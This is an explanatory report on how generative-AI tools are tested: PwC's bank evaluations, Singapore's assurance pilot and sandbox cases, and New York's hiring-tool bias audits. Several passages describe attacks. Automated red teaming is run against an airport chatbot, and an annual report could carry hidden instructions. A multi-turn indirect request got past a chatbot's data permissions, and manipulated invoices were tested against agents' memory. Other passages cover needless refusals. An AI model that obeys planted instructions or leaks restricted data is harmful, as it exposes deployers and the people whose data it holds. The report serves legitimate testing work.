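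The test is also limited because its requirements come from the bank's own instructions to the tool. A high score means that the tool does what the bank told it to do. If the bank forgot to ask for a plain warning about investment risk, the judge would not detect that it was missing. This approach suits a company that wants to know whether its tool works as designed, but an outsider might want criteria that the company did not write.

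PwC describes the comparison with human experts as a sanity check on the automated scores. How reassuring that check is depends on what the testers compare. If experts read 50 drafts and found five that broke the rule on promises, while the judge passed all 50, the judge and the experts would agree on 90 per cent of the drafts even though the judge had missed every breach. The useful figures are the share of real breaches that the judge catches and the share of good drafts that it wrongly fails. PwC has not published either figure, or the number of outputs that the experts read, for any of the three banks. It did report that access to experts was limited.

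PwC says LLM judges should supplement human judgement, not replace it, and banks seem to agree so far. Risk.net's *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely* (2026) found that almost a third of banks had partly automated their tests of generative AI, but few let an LLM judge approve a model on its own.

### Checking answers for errors

At UOB, PwC divided the questions into those with fixed answers (yes/no or multiple choice) and those that call for reasoning. Fixed answers need no LLM judge because a simple program can compare each one with the answer key and fill in a confusion matrix, a table that counts each kind of right and wrong answer.

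Suppose the testers ask ten yes/no questions about each of the ten companies, which gives 100 answers. The true answer is "yes" in 20 cases and "no" in 80.

| | Truth is "yes" | Truth is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers "yes" | 15 | 10 |
| Chatbot answers "no" | 5 | 70 |

The chatbot is right 85 times out of 100, so its accuracy is 85 per cent. That sounds respectable until one notices that a chatbot that always answered "no" would score 80. Precision is the share of its "yes" answers that are correct, here 15 out of 25, or 60 per cent. Recall is the share of true "yes" cases that it finds, 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent. PwC also computed the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number:

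F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this example it is about 67 per cent. A bank that uses the chatbot to find companies with a particular problem would care most about recall, because nobody will look at the five missed cases again.

PwC computed these figures for all questions together and for each question separately. The per-question figures can show that the chatbot handles one topic badly, but each is based on only ten documents. If the chatbot answered a question correctly for all ten companies, its true error rate on that question could still be as high as 26 per cent, even if PwC's arbitrary choice of companies was as good as a random sample.

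Answers that involve reasoning are harder to mark because they can be partly right. PwC therefore uses a language model to split each answer into separate claims. For each claim, the program searches the original document for relevant passages. If it finds some, the LLM judge decides whether they contradict the claim. If it finds none, the claim counts as a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot made it up.

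For example, a sustainability report might state that a company's emissions fell by 12 per cent to 40,000 tonnes, and never mention water. The chatbot might answer that emissions fell by 12 per cent, that they are now 45,000 tonnes, and that the company has halved its water use. The first claim passes, the second is a contradiction and the third is a hallucination. The answer's contradiction and hallucination rates are each one in three.

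This is much more informative than a single mark for the whole paragraph because it shows the bank which sentence to distrust. But each step can go wrong. If the search misses a passage that supports a true claim, the claim counts as invented. An invented claim can also pass if the search finds a relevant passage that does not contradict it. Suppose the report says that the company "aims to reduce its water use", without a figure. That does not strictly contradict the claim that water use has halved, so the claim passes under the procedure as PwC describes it. The pilot report warns about this kind of ambiguity in general. A "faithfulness" score can mean that the source supports an answer or merely that the source does not contradict it.

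PwC tests for omissions separately. It gives the judge the question and the chatbot's answer and asks for a list of any sub-questions the answer leaves out. If the list is empty, the answer counts as complete. The test measures whether the chatbot attempts every part of the question, so a wrong answer can still count as complete.

PwC also measured contradictions and hallucinations in Standard Chartered's emails by comparing each draft with the client's profile, the algorithm's recommendations and the bank's market views. The test treats those inputs as correct, so an email that accurately repeated the algorithm's recommendation of an unsuitable fund would pass.

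### Measuring consistency

At UOB, PwC tested for random variation by running the same prompts repeatedly. For questions with fixed answers, it used what it calls a stability metric:

stability = number of runs that give the most common answer / total number of runs

If the testers ask a chatbot a yes/no question ten times and get eight "yes" and two "no", stability is 0.8, even if the correct answer is "no". PwC's case report mentions an alternative version of the metric that counts the proportion of answers that remain correct, which here would be 0.2.

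The two versions are most useful together. High stability with low correctness suggests a systematic mistake, perhaps a passage the chatbot always misreads. In that case, a user who asks again for reassurance will probably get the same wrong answer. Low stability means the outcome depends partly on chance. Stability on a yes/no question cannot fall below 0.5, because one of the two answers must come up at least half the time, so a score of 0.6 is close to a coin toss.

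Two paragraphs of free text are almost never identical, so PwC needed another measure for reasoning questions and emails. It used cosine similarity. A pre-trained model converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The similarity of two lists a and b is:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows in space, and dividing by it leaves only their directions to compare. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Similarity ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means the arrows point the same way.

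At UOB, PwC reported both the average and the minimum similarity across repeated answers. The minimum matters because an average can hide one answer that differs sharply from the rest. Five answers make ten pairs. If four answers closely resemble each other (0.95 for each pair) and the fifth is about something else (0.40 against each of the others), the average is 0.73, which looks like moderate variation throughout. The minimum of 0.40 shows that at least one pair is far apart. Standard Chartered's first batch had only two drafts per client, so each client had only one pair.

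Cosine similarity measures how closely two emails resemble each other, which is only loosely connected to whether they give a client the same message. "We suggest that you increase your holding in global equities" and "We suggest that you reduce your holding in global equities" share a topic and nearly all their words, so they are likely to score high. Two good emails written in different styles may score lower. The measure can flag drafts for review, but a person or a judge then has to read them.

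### What "robustness" covered

In the two Singapore cases, robustness meant mainly that the tool gave consistent outputs to repeated requests. The UOB test design refers to running "the same or similar questions", which could include rewordings, but the account of PwC's testing mentions only the same prompts. Standard Chartered's test also included edge cases that the case report calls "non-adversarial", meaning honest inputs from unusual clients rather than attempts to trick the tool.

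Neither case report describes an attack. Leaving attacks out is reasonable when only a bank's own staff can use the tool, the testers have a few weeks, and the bank is mainly worried about wrong answers. But UOB's chatbot reads documents that other companies wrote, and a company could hide an instruction in its annual report. UOB's technical team checks each document and the system has automatic filters, but PwC's tests provide no evidence of whether either safeguard works against hidden instructions. A buyer who read only that PwC had tested the chatbot's "robustness" could easily assume that the tests covered this risk.

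The tests also could not show what happens when the system around the model is under strain. PwC never saw UOB's chatbot run in production, where many people use it at once and it shares infrastructure with other applications.

At Virgin Money, robustness was one of the nine qualities on the list. The two companies have not published how they defined or measured it. Chris Heys, the PwC partner who led the work, says in the interview that the assistant was "quite secure" and gave robust and reliable answers "lots of the time".

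### Virgin Money's jump from 40 to 85 per cent

PwC's *Virgin Money's testing GenAI transformation* (2025) reports that best-practice prompting raised the accuracy of the bank's AI assistant from 40 to 85 per cent. A joint team examined 1,464 outputs.

An interview with Nidhi Agarwal, then the bank's chief model risk officer, helps explain the jump. Agarwal says the error rate was around 60 per cent when staff asked the assistant questions without pointing it to particular documents, and fell "massively" when they named the documents. An error rate of 60 per cent is an accuracy of 40 per cent, so the two figures probably describe the same finding. If so, much of the improvement came from naming the documents.

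PwC does not report how many of the 1,464 outputs each percentage is based on, what counted as accurate, or whether the team asked the same questions before and after. Reusing the questions would matter because prompts refined on one set tend to do less well on a new set. Still, even if each percentage were based on only 100 outputs, sampling error would be about ten points or less either way, so the 45-point gap is too large to be chance. Language models have improved a great deal since this test, so the exact percentages are more dated than the method.

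The result was useful to the bank because it showed that the assistant's accuracy depended heavily on the people using it. PwC says that high accuracy required well-trained staff, and Virgin Money was preparing user training when Agarwal gave the interview. The 85 per cent figure therefore applies to the assistant when used carefully. If half the questions came from staff who followed the guidance and half from staff who didn't, overall accuracy would be about 63 per cent. Finding the real figure would require sampling what employees actually type, which is closer to a test of controls on the training than to another test of the model.

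Even with good prompts, about one output in seven was wrong. Agarwal was satisfied with the document summaries, but a few of the assistant's other functions hallucinated more than the bank would tolerate, so the bank added further controls and guardrails. PwC does not describe these measures or report a second test with them in place. The test results went to the bank's AI Council, an internal committee that weighs the value of each new use.

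### How the three tests treated bias

Virgin Money is the only one of the three banks where PwC tested for bias, and almost nothing about the outcome is public. PwC says the team identified risks in the assistant's "accuracy, robustness, and bias". It gives no examples, pass mark or error rates by group, and it doesn't name the groups. Readers therefore can't tell whether the testers found a clumsy phrase or a pattern of worse advice for older customers.

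Kalantzaki's slides give a better idea of how such a test might work. Kalantzaki, one of the bank's co-authors on the joint paper, presents a case study of a bias test on an off-the-shelf banking chatbot. The slides do not link the test to PwC's engagement, so it may have been separate work. A language model generates altered versions of a user's question, and the chatbot answers both the original and the altered questions. An LLM judge then compares the answers for consistency, produces a "differential score" and labels the result "bias" or "no bias".

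For instance, the original question might come from a 35-year-old man who asks whether to fix his mortgage for two years or five. An altered version changes him to a woman, or to someone aged 68, and keeps the income and loan the same. If the chatbot explains the options to the man but tells the woman to consult an adviser, the judge should flag the pair. The judge needs instructions about which differences count, because some are legitimate. A lender may have good reason to discuss retirement income with a 68-year-old, for example. The judge also needs a baseline from repeated runs of the same question. Kalantzaki presents the design without results and does not define the scores.

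At UOB, PwC and the bank considered bias, rated its likely impact as low to medium, and left it out of the tests. They reasoned that staff review every output before the bank uses it in a decision, which may mitigate the risk. The chatbot's purpose also supports their choice. It is an internal tool that answers questions about companies from public documents, so its answers could only indirectly lead to a person being treated unfairly. With limited time, it made sense to test accuracy first.

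Human review is a weaker reason for not testing bias, because the same staff also review the outputs for mistakes, and PwC and UOB still rated inaccuracy as a high risk and tested it thoroughly. Bias is arguably harder for a reviewer to catch. A reviewer can find a wrong figure by checking the source document, but has to compare many answers to see a systematic difference between groups. Experiments could show whether reviewers correct biased outputs, but PwC did not test this at UOB.

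At Standard Chartered, PwC and the bank left out the bias category at an earlier stage. The bank's list of possible risks had a category for unfair treatment of customers and employees, with sexist language and poor service to under-represented groups as examples, but they chose two others as most relevant: internal compliance, and trust and reputation. This fits the bank's main concern that a draft might break the rules on investment advice. The internal compliance category does include discriminatory language, so PwC's judge may have checked for it. That check would catch an offensive sentence in one email, but not a tendency to write more cautiously to women than to men with the same savings.

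A first test for such a tendency would have required only 40 more drafts. The testers could have copied the 20 client profiles, changed the client's sex or age, generated two drafts for each copy and compared their content with the originals. The two drafts for each unchanged client would have provided the baseline. The result might well have been reassuring, since the tool masks personal details.

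Such a test would still cover only the email tool. A separate algorithm produces the investment recommendations, and PwC used it as a reference for marking the drafts. If the algorithm steered women towards lower-return products, an accurate email would repeat that advice, and the email would pass PwC's accuracy test. To test whether clients receive fair advice, PwC would have needed to examine the algorithm and the relationship managers' edits as well as the drafts.

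### Time, cost and who may rely on the results

PwC spent about 520 hours on each of the two Singapore tests, with a team of five for Standard Chartered and ten for UOB. Including the banks' own time, the totals were about 620 hours for Standard Chartered and 600 for UOB. Many other tests in the same pilot took 50 to 100 hours in total, though a few took hundreds. More hours do not necessarily mean a better test. At Standard Chartered, the hours went into planning, building the automated checks, writing prompts for the judge, expert review and reporting. Before this work began, both sides also spent considerable time on contracts and internal risk reviews.

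Computing was a trivial part of the cost. The language models used for the Standard Chartered test cost a few hundred dollars. An LLM judge saves labour on marking, but people still have to define a good answer precisely enough for a machine to use. Most of that work need not be repeated, so a second test of the same tool should be much cheaper than the first. Bates suggests using the same judge to monitor a system after launch. This would suit a tool whose underlying model keeps changing, provided that the bank can feed its outputs to the judge automatically. UOB would first need a way to do this, because someone there had to copy every answer by hand.

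All three projects were advisory testing in substance, although PwC describes its role at Virgin Money as "testing and assurance". The Standard Chartered report ends with a disclaimer that nobody should use it for any purpose other than the pilot, and that neither PwC nor the bank accepts liability for it, including for negligence. A customer of the bank who reads that PwC tested the email tool learns that a capable firm spent three person-months on it, but not whether the tool passed.

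PwC has not added a comparable case in Singapore since. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) lists 13 newer tests, all by other firms. PwC is, however, among the companies that have shown interest in Singapore's new accreditation programme for AI testers.

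## Tests by specialist firms in Singapore's assurance programme

PwC's tests at Standard Chartered and UOB were two of 17 in Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot. Specialist testing firms carried out the rest, on applications that ranged from an airport's chatbot to a tool that scores job interviews. Between February and May 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and its parent, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's technology and media regulator, brought together 16 testing firms and 17 organisations that deploy AI. The case reports follow a common outline, so readers can compare how firms approached similar problems.

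### What the 17 organisations wanted to know

The AI Verify Foundation required an outside tester for every case. The tester had to examine the whole application, not just its language model, and checking a company's policies did not count as testing. Auditors would call this substantive testing. Nine of the applications in the pilot were in full use, seven had a limited group of users and one was still in testing. Twelve served an organisation's own staff.

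Each deployer chose the risks that mattered most to it, although there was not always time to test all of them.

| Risk | Applications, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Inaccuracy, including incomplete or unstable answers | 15 |
| Breach of rules specific to the use | 9 |
| Unsafe content | 9 |
| Damage to reputation | 5 |
| Unfair bias | 5 |
| Weak security | 3 |
| Disclosure of data | 3 |
| Lack of transparency to users | 1 |

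The low count for bias is partly due to the mix of applications, since a tool that rewrites computer code has few opportunities to treat groups of people differently. It may also be low because deployers chose what to test. Staff soon complain about wrong answers, but a deployer can easily overlook a pattern of slightly worse answers for one group.

Only five of the 17 tests used a benchmark, a standard set of prompts with fixed marking criteria. Benchmarks suited general risks such as toxic language, but no public benchmark contains questions about a particular company's documents. Testers therefore wrote their own material. Ten tests simulated unusual situations, nine built data for the specific use and seven tried red teaming. The most common difficulty, found in 13 tests, was finding or generating suitable test data. Fourteen tests used LLMs to mark the outputs and 13 used human reviewers,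 often to check the LLMs' marking.

Most testers used a few hundred test cases, which is enough to measure common failures but not to find rare ones. If an application fails on a share p of prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n randomly chosen prompts is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs once in 10,000 prompts, testing 300 prompts gives a 3 per cent chance of seeing it, and testing 10,000 gives a 63 per cent chance. Reaching 99.99 per cent would take about 92,000 prompts. Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI incorrectly put the number needed for 99.99 per cent confidence at about 10,000 in the pilot report, and IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) repeats the figure.

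### Altering job seekers' profiles

The programme's most detailed account of a bias test dates from 2026, after the pilot had become a continuing "sandbox". It concerns SEEK, which runs online job marketplaces in Asia and Australasia. On SEEK's JobStreet site, a language model compares a job seeker's profile with a job advertisement, explains how well they match and suggests how the applicant could stand out. A biased explanation might discourage some people from applying for jobs they could do.

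AI Verify Foundation's *Job Matching with Personalised Insights* describes how the testing firm AIDX looked for such bias. AIDX used a language model to invent about 30 candidates in each of three industries: office administration, information technology, and hospitality and tourism. For the bias test, it took 10 to 15 candidates per industry and reworded each profile ten ways without changing the qualifications. It also made copies that differed in one attribute. SEEK paired the profiles with real advertisements from April 2026, ran them through a copy of its live system and sent the responses to AIDX. An LLM judge compared the response to each altered profile with the response to the original.

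The alterations fell into five categories:

- race, covering Singapore's four main groups
- gender and sexuality
- language that hints at an elite upbringing
- the prestige of past employers
- education, including famous universities and a preference for degrees over skills certificates

The reworded profiles provide the baseline. Suppose that rewording a profile noticeably changes 6 of 100 explanations, and that replacing a Chinese name with a Malay one changes 8. The difference of two could easily be chance. It would be more worrying if all eight changes made the Malay candidate sound less suitable while the six from rewording went both ways. AIDX's judge measured how much the responses varied, and that measure alone could miss the difference in direction.

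Some changes in response may also be fair. If the explanation improves when testers change a candidate's former employer to a famous bank, the improvement might reflect only the bank's prestige, or it might reflect something useful about the candidate's experience. A change based on race has no such justification, so a single bias score across all five categories would combine changes that may be fair with changes that are not.

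AIDX generated about 5,000 profiles for this test from no more than about 100 invented people. Fifty versions of one hotel receptionist's profile can show how sensitive the model is to wording, but they add little evidence about how it treats receptionists with different careers.

The test did not cover age, religion, nationality, marital status or disability. It also left out the separate system that selects "validated" candidates, the only ones who receive an explanation. If that system rejected more women than men, AIDX's test would not have detected it. The work, including the tests for invented claims, harmful content and attacks, took AIDX 40 working days and SEEK four. The AI Verify Foundation has published no scores.

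### Identical answers at MIND Interview

MIND Interview, a Taiwanese company, sells a tool that scores candidates' answers to an employer's three most important interview questions. Hiring managers see the scores, but candidates do not. In the 2025 pilot, Fairly AI (now called Asenion) created profiles that differed by sex, race or both and gave all of them the same answers. Fairly AI then calculated impact ratios and set a pass mark of 80 per cent, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI-enabled Candidate Screening and Evaluation* (2025).

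The pass mark comes from the US "four-fifths rule", under which a selection rate below 80 per cent of another group's may indicate bias. That rule is too lenient for this experiment. Suppose the tool gives a good score to 50 of 100 men and 41 of 100 women who submitted the same answers. The impact ratio is 0.82, so the tool passes. Among real applicants, differences in answer quality might explain such a gap, but here the answers are identical, so the ratio should be close to 1 apart from random variation. Fairly ran the scoring repeatedly and used statistics to work out how many runs it needed, but the number is not public.

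It is also unclear how the tool would receive a candidate's sex or race. The AI Verify Foundation lists only the answers as input to the scoring model. If the model never receives the rest of the profile, changing those details cannot affect the score, and a perfect impact ratio would be uninformative. Bias could still enter through the answers, because women and men may describe the same achievement differently. A test with fixed wording cannot show whether the tool scores both descriptions fairly.

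Fairly also tested whether the tool scored good answers above the average and bad answers below it. This test is easy to pass, since a tool that gave every good answer 51 and every bad answer 49 would succeed. Fairly then compared the scores with those from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Agreement between two models is weak evidence of accuracy, since both may be biased towards the same polished phrases. The impact ratios and the number of profiles have not been made public.

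### Attackers and simulated travellers at Changi Airport

Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, answers travellers' questions on topics such as check-in, transit and shops. Anyone can use it, so the airport was concerned about harmful answers as well as wrong ones. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* covers two tests by different firms.

PRISM Eval, a Paris firm, tested the chatbot AskMax with automated red teaming. Its software writes a hostile prompt, examines the reply, revises the prompt and tries again. It sent AskMax about 27,000 prompts in six areas, including hate, illegal activities and violence. An LLM judge graded each reply from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information. A grade of 3 or more counted as a successful attack.

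PRISM Eval's software reports the average number of steps it takes to get an undesirable reply. Suppose it needs 20 steps to extract smuggling advice from an ordinary language model and 200 to extract it from AskMax. The airport would learn that such advice is much harder to get from AskMax, but not how often travellers receive harmful advice, because the software searches for weak points with prompts that do not resemble travellers' questions. PRISM Eval compared AskMax with language models on its leaderboard, but a chatbot that looks up airport documents differs considerably from a language model alone. There is no accepted threshold for a "sufficiently robust" public chatbot, so the airport had to rely on its own expectations.

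Guardrails AI, based in San Francisco, simulated ordinary customers instead. Its software generated about 100 multi-turn conversations on each topic in the airport's knowledge base, and three automated judges marked the replies. One checked every claim against the knowledge base, another checked for toxic language, and the third checked for questions that AskMax refused even though the knowledge base contained the answer. Guardrails AI needed three or four rounds of adjustment to align the judges with the airport's criteria, and its staff then reviewed a sample of conversations from every topic.

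The check for needless refusals balances the red teaming, because a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect result from PRISM Eval but be useless to travellers.

A hundred conversations per topic give only a rough failure rate. If ten contain an invented fact, the true rate for conversations of that kind could be from about 5 to 18 per cent. The simulated travellers may also be easier or harder to satisfy than real ones.

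Both firms looked only at the chatbot's final replies. AskMax filters incoming questions, retrieves documents, writes a reply and checks it before sending, so a tester who sees a refusal can't tell which part produced it. AIDX encountered a related problem at JobStreet, where a crash or timeout can look like a deliberate refusal. A tester who counts crashes as refusals will give an unreliable system a better safety score than it deserves.

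The AI Verify Foundation gives no attack success rates or failure rates for AskMax. Guardrails AI changed its priorities partway through after noticing recurring patterns, but those are confidential too. PRISM Eval planned to retest after improvements, but no outcome is public. It acknowledged that its software was largely intended for language models and that tests of complete chatbots need more techniques suited to their context.

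### Faulty records in an anti-money-laundering tool

Resilience can also mean coping with bad data. Tookitaki sells software that alerts banks to possible money laundering. Its FinMate tool summarises each alert for an investigator and answers follow-up questions. As AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025) explains, the testing firm Resaro had no real client data, so it built artificial alerts whose facts it knew.

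Resaro tested 400 summaries. Two hundred were in English and covered alerts involving different numbers of people, and 100 were in Mandarin. For the other 100, Resaro corrupted the underlying records by filling empty fields with nonsense, adding typing errors, entering negative ages and huge risk scores, and making related fields contradict each other. A language model extracted the facts from each summary, and a program compared them with the correct ones. Resaro then calculated precision and recall for the extracted facts, the same measures PwC used at UOB.

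These measures work well when the record is sound, but when it is damaged, it is unclear what a correct summary would be. If a record gives a customer's age as −42, a summary that repeats the number is faithful to the record but useless to the investigator. A summary that omits the age loses a point for recall. The best response is probably to flag the error, but this raises neither score unless the tester includes it in the list of expected facts. The published account does not explain how Resaro scored such cases. One of its lessons is that FinMate needs explicit instructions for handling anomalies, which suggests that the tool did not always handle them well.

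Resaro also sent 300 questions to FinMate's chatbot, some with typing errors and some that asked for forbidden data. Its instructions to the model that generated the questions called for ambiguous cases but also required every question to be "clear, specific, and unambiguous". If the model followed the second instruction, it might have produced few of the vague questions that investigators ask when they are in a hurry.

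The test took Resaro about 120 hours and Tookitaki about 30. Computing cost roughly 290 Singapore dollars. The precision and recall figures are not public.

### From outputs to components

IMDA's starter kit, a set of voluntary guidelines, recommends testing an application's outputs first and then its components, because an output test can reveal a failure without revealing its cause. IMDA issued version 1.0 in January 2026, drawing on the pilot and on comments from more than 60 companies. This version covers five risks: inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to hostile prompts. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* shows that the 2025 draft covered all of these except bias.

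IMDA says a tester can examine a component in isolation or run the application with and without it. For example, a recruitment tool might have a filter that removes signs of a candidate's sex from CVs. To test the filter in isolation, the tester would run 100 CVs through it and check the output for any remaining signs. Deleting "male" isn't enough, because "completed National Service" also suggests that a candidate is a Singaporean man. The tester could then compare shortlisting rates with the filter on and off. If the gap between men's and women's rates is six percentage points without the filter and five with it, the filter does little to reduce the gap and the main cause lies elsewhere.

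To address bias, IMDA suggests checking the filters and the model's standing instructions before replacing or retraining the model, which costs more. The tester should still rerun the whole application afterwards, because changing the instructions can have unintended effects.

Component tests can also expose faults when the outputs look right. The pilot's best example comes from Changi General Hospital, where a tool summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up care. The testing firm SoftServe compared the tool's final output with a medical expert's, then added two tests inside the process. One compared the facts the tool extracted with verified facts. The other ran the extracted facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines and checked the resulting recommendation. If a report mentioned three polyps and the tool counted two, the guidelines might still recommend the same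 follow-up. The final recommendation would then be correct, and only the test of extracted facts would catch the mistake before it affected another patient. Both added tests could use ordinary programs instead of an LLM judge.

The starter kit divides bias tests of outputs into two types. Perturbation tests alter an attribute, as AIDX did. Parity tests compare results across groups of different people, and most require the tester to know the right answer for each person. IMDA lists ten measures of parity and warns that no application can satisfy them all. For example, suppose 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants are qualified, and a tool selects exactly those 80 people. The tool selects qualified men and women at the same rate, but its impact ratio is 30/50, or 0.6, which fails the four-fifths rule. The tester has to decide which measure matters before looking at the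 results. IMDA suggests that an employer who wants to avoid missing good candidates, and has staff to review the shortlist, should compare the share of qualified people selected from each group.

IMDA sets no universal pass mark. It also recommends no public benchmark for bias, because each use needs its own definition of fairness. This is sensible, since a medical tool and a shopping assistant should not have to meet the same standard, but two firms could both follow the kit and reach opposite conclusions about the same recruitment tool. IMDA suggests testing at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic, but an application that passes all 30 could still fail on almost 10 per cent of similar prompts.

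### Tests of agents in the sandbox

The sandbox replaced the pilot on 7 July 2025. *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections* (Siew, 2025) reported that the sandbox's scope would include data leakage, hidden or hostile instructions, and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. By May 2026 the programme had covered 30 applications, including the original 17.

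The most informative of the newer cases is the test of CityInsights, a chatbot that managers at the property group City Developments Limited use to query company data. One agent checks a user's permissions and passes the question to another agent that specialises in a field such as hotels or finance. AI Verify Foundation's *CityInsights* reports the test's findings. The testing firm Knovel Engineering ran about 1,000 interactions, using seven accounts with different permissions and four fields of data.

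Knovel found that users could get data they weren't permitted to see by asking the chatbot several legitimate questions and then requesting the data indirectly. The chatbot refused the same indirect request in a new conversation. Neither the long conversation nor the indirect wording was enough by itself, so testing each question in a new conversation would have missed the flaw.

The chatbot also gave inconsistent figures, such as reporting the average time left on one property's leases as 0.02 years in one answer and 0.0177 in another. These figures match when rounded to two decimal places, although the AI Verify Foundation presents the discrepancy as more than a rounding difference. More seriously, the chatbot sometimes answered "unknown" when the database contained a value.

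City Developments fixed the problems and Knovel tested again. The permissions could no longer be bypassed and the figures were consistent, but the chatbot now refused to explain its reasoning, although it had explained it properly before. Knovel noticed because it also retested functions that had worked the first time. The numbers of passes and fails are not public, so it is unclear how common the failures were. Knovel spent about 240 hours on the two rounds.

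Asenion tested Savos, a recruitment system from impress.ai that scores CVs and interviews candidates by chat without human supervision. According to AI Verify Foundation's *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally*, if an attack succeeded, Asenion stopped and rated the risk as high. Otherwise it continued until it could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was no more than 1 per cent. If the attacks are independent, the system has to withstand 299 in a row, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The rule is useful for deciding whether to launch, but it gives little indication of how bad a problem is, since a system that fails on the first attack gets the same rating as one that fails on the 290th.

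For bias, Asenion drew on a library of 50,000 invented CVs and calculated impact ratios by race, gender and their combinations. It also created a sample with the same proportions as Singapore's population, to show who would be affected in practice. Small groups get few CVs in such a sample. In a sample of 1,000, a group that makes up 3 per cent of the population has 30 CVs, and if half of them pass, the margin of error for their pass rate is about 18 percentage points. The impact ratios covered the scoring features. The published account does not describe any comparison of the questions the autonomous interviewer asks different groups, although easier follow-up questions give a candidate a better chance to impress. Asenion's bias results are confidential.

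In a third case, Knovel tested accounting agents from the company Earlybird with about 100 documents, some of them blurred, skewed or rotated. The agents remember past transactions, so Knovel also checked whether a manipulated invoice could affect how they treated later ones. AI Verify Foundation's *Agents for Financial Accounting and Reporting* reports that the agents "performed reliably" and contained isolated attacks, but gives no error rates. It also says the memory tests showed a need for more safeguards, but doesn't describe what went wrong.

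### Volunteers, confidentiality and repeat tests

Participants volunteer for the programme, and the AI Verify Foundation offers them a chance to showcase their work, so a company that expected an embarrassing result would have little reason to apply. The foundation also prefers applications that would teach it something new, which makes the cases more varied but less representative. Even if all the scores were public, nobody could use them to estimate how many recruitment tools in Singapore are biased.

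Confidentiality affects the methods as well as the results. Ten of the testers in the pilot used their own proprietary platforms, and some were reluctant to reveal much about how they attack a system. The Changi case shows that red teaming is feasible with about 50 hours of the tester's time, but an outsider cannot repeat the attacks.

No published case has a second firm repeating the first firm's test. AskMax had two testers, but they examined mostly different risks with different methods. At City Developments, Knovel repeated its own test after repairs. It is therefore unknown how much a result depends on the choice of tester. Participants in the pilot wanted standards under which two testers would reach the same outcome for the same system, according to the AI Verify Foundation. As a fairly inexpensive first step, AIDX could give its 5,000 profiles and SEEK's responses to another firm,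 which would mark them with its own judge.

Singapore is now working on common testing methods. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) announced a proposal for an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming of generative AI. The foundation's new accreditation programme will assess whether testing firms have the skills and are ready to do the work. Accreditation could keep out incompetent testers, but two competent firms may still reach different results if they choose different prompts, judges and pass marks.

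## Bias audits of hiring tools under New York's law

Singapore's testers described their methods but kept their scores private, whereas New York City requires employers to publish theirs. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The city has enforced the law since 5 July 2023. The posted summaries are the largest public record of any one kind of AI test.

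### What the auditor calculates

The arithmetic comes from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The auditor sorts applicants by sex, by seven categories of race or ethnicity, and by the fourteen combinations of the two. Each group's selection rate is the number selected divided by the number who applied. The auditor then compares each group with the most successful one:

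impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a hiring tool advances 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8 and the men's is 1. A complete audit contains 23 such ratios.

Some tools only give each applicant a score. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above the median. Scoring rates then replace selection rates in the formula. The auditor doesn't need to know each employer's cut-off, but the audit can miss bias at that cut-off. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median of 60, so the ratio of scoring rates is 1. If the employer interviews only people who score 90 or more, and 20 men and 5 women do, the ratio of interview rates is 0.25. *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression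 Metrics* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) makes this objection, and uses theoretical examples and real recruitment data to show that the median measure can underestimate bias. An earlier draft of the rule compared groups' average scores, which the paper found no more reliable.

The auditor must normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool in use, and may pool records from several employers. An employer may rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The auditor may use test data, such as invented applicants, when real records are too few for a statistically significant result. The auditor leaves out applicants of unknown sex or race but must report how many there were. The auditor may also exclude from the ratios any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, if it publishes the group's size and rate.

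*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) says the rule does not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone, the whole decision process or some part of it. For the hiring assistant described earlier, an auditor would publish a ratio of 1 after testing the model but 0.78 after testing the shortlist, because the filter on career breaks meant that 14 per cent of women were shortlisted, against 18 per cent of men.

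### The four-fifths benchmark

Auditors usually compare these ratios with 0.8, following the four-fifths rule that Fairly AI applied in Singapore's pilot. The rule appears in US federal guidelines of 1978. Enforcement agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, but the rule is not the legal definition of discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes the federal employment regulator, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), calling the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

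The benchmark now matters less to federal enforcement. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a practice has unequal results but there is no proof of intent to discriminate. The order did not repeal the civil rights statute that allows such claims, so applicants can still sue. Auditors were still using the benchmark in 2026.

New York's law sets no pass mark. In one of the department's worked examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. The numbers are invented and the groups are tiny, but an employer with real results like these could publish them and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. Any discrimination claim would fall under other laws, which a different city agency enforces.

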